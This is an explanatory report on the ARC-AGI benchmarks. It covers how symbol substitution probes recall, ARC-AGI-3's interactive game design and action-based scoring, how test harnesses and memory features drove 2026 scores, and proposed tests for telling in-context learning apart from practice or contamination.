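Changing the symbols in a puzzle tests whether a language model depends on having seen it in its usual form. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. They first wrote the grids as digits separated by spaces, because a tokeniser may otherwise merge "8686" into two tokens and hide the pattern of single digits. The model solved 85 puzzles.

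They then replaced each digit with a random token from the model's vocabulary. If 8 becomes "falls" and 6 becomes "+#", the row 8 6 8 6 becomes "falls +# falls +#". Each digit had the same replacement throughout a puzzle, so the puzzle's rule still applied. Across five random sets of tokens, the model solved an average of 44 ± 6 puzzles.

Recall of the original digits can't easily explain those 44 successes. It could explain some of the 41 losses, but so could the unfamiliar tokens, since the tests on random patterns showed that models copy rare tokens less reliably. Digits may also help for reasons other than recall, for example because 0 suggests an empty background.

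Mirchandani and colleagues ran a second test that can serve as a control. They generated new sequences with operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating tokens. The same model completed 75% of these correctly with ordinary symbols and 58% with random ones, so it kept 77% of its score. If random tokens had lowered the ARC score by the same proportion, the model would have solved about 66 puzzles. It solved about 22 fewer, which could reflect recall of public puzzles. This is only weak evidence, because whole grids contain many more tokens than most of the generated sequences and so give the model more chances to make a mistake.

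Experimenters can run a similar test with letter-string analogies, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", by changing the order of the alphabet.

Random tokens would stop a model from using the colour code, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of having practised on millions of generated puzzles. A model that had learned "let green cells fall" as a general operation could apply it just as well to cells marked "falls". A strong reasoning model might also translate the tokens back into digits before solving the puzzle. Testing for dense practice therefore requires new kinds of rules, not just new symbols.

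A correct grid also doesn't show which rule the model used. In the small puzzle at the start, the rules "green cells fall until something blocks them" and "green cells move to the bottom row" give the same answer for any input with no green cell above a magenta one. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right output on ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

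## Interactive puzzles without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, has 135 environments, each a small game. The player gets no examples of the rules, unlike in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

When a language model plays, a program puts each new picture of the game into the prompt, and the model replies with an action. The weights stay fixed, so anything the model learns during a game is in-context learning. No experimenter chooses demonstrations for the model, so it has to gather its own evidence by trying actions.

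### What the player meets

At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something on the screen moves, and takes one action. Each environment allows some combination of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The levels come in a fixed order, starting with an easy one that shows how the game works. In later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

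In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner, but nothing on the screen explains this.

Learning the controls takes little information. If five keys had five known functions, but the player didn't know which key did what, there would be 5! = 120 possible assignments, or about 6.9 bits. Nobody can list the possible goals and mechanics this way, so nobody can calculate exactly how much information a whole environment must supply.

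### Safeguards against recall and luck

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the environments contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys and flowers, and avoid conventions such as green for "go". They rely on the same Core Knowledge as the earlier puzzles. Their public names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

Only 25 of the games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. Unlike in ARC-AGI-2, the designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

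The public games do not rule out item recall. The same moves always have the same effect, and the benchmark's creators released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves. A model that had memorised those moves could also score 100% without using the grid.

The designers also tested whether the environments differed enough from one another. They considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if each separate program has 200 lines, the environments are too similar if a joint program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both. Two environments that share half their code would need a joint program of about 300 lines and would pass, so the test catches only near-duplicates. It also compares the environments only with each other, not with the many commercial games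 a model may have read about.

To rule out luck, the designers had a program take up to a million random actions in each environment, and no level after the first could be won this way. They also set a general limit of 1 win in 10,000 random attempts per level, but allowed leeway on first levels, such as that of the game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 attempts.

### Scoring by the number of actions

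The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a player who understands a game wastes fewer of them. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

A level that the model doesn't complete scores 0. Later levels count for more. In an environment with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the environment score is

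$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

Suppose the baselines for the first three levels of a five-level game are 10, 20 and 30 actions. A model completes them in 10, 40 and 50 actions and gets no further. Its level scores are 1, (20/40)² = 0.25 and (30/50)² = 0.36, so the environment score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.36) / 15 = 17.2%. Matching the baseline on all three levels would have given a score of 40%.

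Official tests stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it completes scores at least 4%.

The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Ten people tried each environment, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it.

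In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The models must therefore have failed most of the easy first levels or needed several times as many actions as people did.

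### New games mistaken for old ones

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why models did so badly, using 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. The reviewers wrote down the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Both models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar mechanics for those of games they already knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout and scored 0%. In cd82, it mistook the paint for falling sand or for part of the colouring game Flood-It. The models then wasted actions on moves that suited the familiar games.

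This is task recognition, but the model recognizes the wrong task. Contamination usually raises scores, but here knowledge from training lowered them, so a model that scores near zero may still be using such knowledge.

The most common problem was that the models recognized what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the container and had observed by step 6 that another applied paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

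Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but the model clicked on each target and never recovered. Completing one level is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the game, just as a correct grid in the earlier puzzles doesn't show which rule the solver used.

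The evidence that familiar games misled the models is direct but not conclusive. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs that prompted it to describe how it interpreted the game, which may have encouraged comparisons with known games. A model could also mention Breakout without acting on the comparison. A better test would keep a game's mechanics but redraw it so it no longer looked like Breakout. Higher scores on the redrawn version would indicate that the resemblance had hurt performance.

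### From under 1% to near 100%

Scores rose quickly over the rest of 2026. The table gives percentage scores under two test setups, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | – |
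| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 70.3 | 100 |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Standard scores for the last three models. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 is inferred from ARC Prize's results list, where the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match those models' adapter scores.

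The early scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones because the prompt changed. The March prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward.

Many models have not made similar gains. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. These results show that a model can do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and still do poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

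### What a harness changes

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what goes into each prompt, what is kept from earlier turns, and whether the model can use tools such as a code interpreter. Two harnesses can therefore give the same model very different material to learn from.

The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes in its replies and discards the rest of the model's reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses *compaction*, which shortens older parts of a conversation so that the model can still draw on them.

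OpenAI had argued for such features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of one game with retained reasoning and compaction. No frontier model had got past the first level of that game in the official harness. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize defended its harness as a fair way to compare models without settings specific to one provider.

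GPT-6 Astra's Standard score of 62.7% measures how well it plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down, under the same conditions as every other model. Its adapter score of 99.9% measures how well it plays with its developer's own memory system. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap can't come from extra knowledge of the games.

Memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this adapter score is 34 points above the model's best Standard score. With reasoning off, the adapter should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping the conversation itself.

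TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

A harness can also contain human knowledge of the games. In a test described in *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses using three public games, and the benchmark's creators then tried them on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with and without it. The TR87 result shows that the model could read that game's grids well enough to win when it had a suitable strategy, but not that it could do the same in BP35.

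### Coding agents on the public games

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an agent that could write and run code. The first kept a description of each game in words. The second also had to write the game's rules as a program, and the third received extra prompts to simplify that program. The fourth also had to replay its past actions in the program and check that the program reproduced every recorded grid exactly.

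The main experiment used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each of the four versions once on each of the 25 public games. The version with exact checking always scored highest, sometimes only narrowly, and used far more resources. Changing the model or its reasoning effort often mattered more than changing the version. All four versions had files, code and a continuing conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how much those features helped.

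With GPT-5.6 Sol at its two highest effort settings, the version with exact checking completed every public level and scored about 99%. At the highest setting, the version that described games in words also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Completing the public levels at that setting therefore did not require writing the rules as a program.

Rodionov warns that the model was released after the public games and that nobody had tested these agents on hidden games, so the results show only that the public set has become too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% came from a simpler harness and harder, semi-private games. The gap between 7.8% and 99% could therefore reflect the harness, the games' difficulty, contamination or all three.

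Other systems also scored close to 100% on the public games in July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 100.0% for Tycho and 99.9% for Retrodict, two systems that test proposed rules against evidence from the game. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, replaced a system of several cooperating agents with a single agent and a page of instructions, and report a better trade-off between score and cost.

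The annual competition gives better evidence about hidden games, because its entries run offline on the fully private set. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. A press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says the runner-up finished 1.4 points behind. The entrants built their systems for this benchmark, so their scores show that such preparation can carry over to unseen games, but not how well a general-purpose model would do without it.

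### Learning, practice or better memory

Better memory explains much of the difference between the two harnesses, but not the whole rise since March. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had to rely on their own notes in the Standard harness, yet Astra scored 55 points higher.

Some of that gain may come from better notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. Astra recorded where each control was, what it did and which moves should come next, in a compact notation it made up as it played. Giving Astra's notes on a game to GPT-5.6 Sol could test how much they matter. If Sol then played well, its main difficulty would have been finding or recording the rules, not applying them.

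Training on similar games could also have raised the scores. A developer could generate many practice games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier grid puzzles. Practice would help less because the hidden games have different mechanics, but a model could still learn general habits, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. The more widely those habits work, the more they count as learning how to explore rather than as preparation for the test.

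The semi-private set is also more exposed than ARC-AGI-2's was, because companies never received the answers to that one. In ARC-AGI-3, the company running the model receives every frame of a game, so the record of a successful run contains a complete solution. By September, Astra had solved nearly all the semi-private games through OpenAI's interface. If a company kept such records and trained on them, later scores could reflect item recall. The September scores are less likely to reflect such recall, because no earlier model had come close to completing the set.

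Astra's efficiency doesn't settle the question either. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A very fast learner would play like this, but so would a model that recognised the type of game and skipped exploration. The first level of each game should help to tell them apart, because a model that has to learn the controls will usually use some moves to find out what they do, whereas one that recognises the type of game can go straight for the goal.

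A tester could get a zero-shot baseline by starting a model on the fourth level without the record of the first three, then compare that with a run that includes the record. If the record made no difference, the model probably hadn't needed to learn from those levels.

Changing a rule would give a stronger test, much as flipped labels do for familiar classification tasks. Suppose a new level looks and behaves like the earlier ones, except that the key that used to push blocks now pulls them. A model that learns from what it sees should adjust after a few moves, while one that relies on its memory of a familiar game would keep trying to push. Testers would have to run the same change with people, because people would also take a few moves to notice it.

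Testers could check whether the semi-private games have leaked through company interfaces by running models with downloadable weights offline on both the semi-private and the fully private games. A model that did much better on the semi-private games, after allowing for any difference in difficulty, may have trained on records of them. For models that run only on a company's servers, testers would need new games for each release, with mechanics found in neither the public nor the semi-private set.
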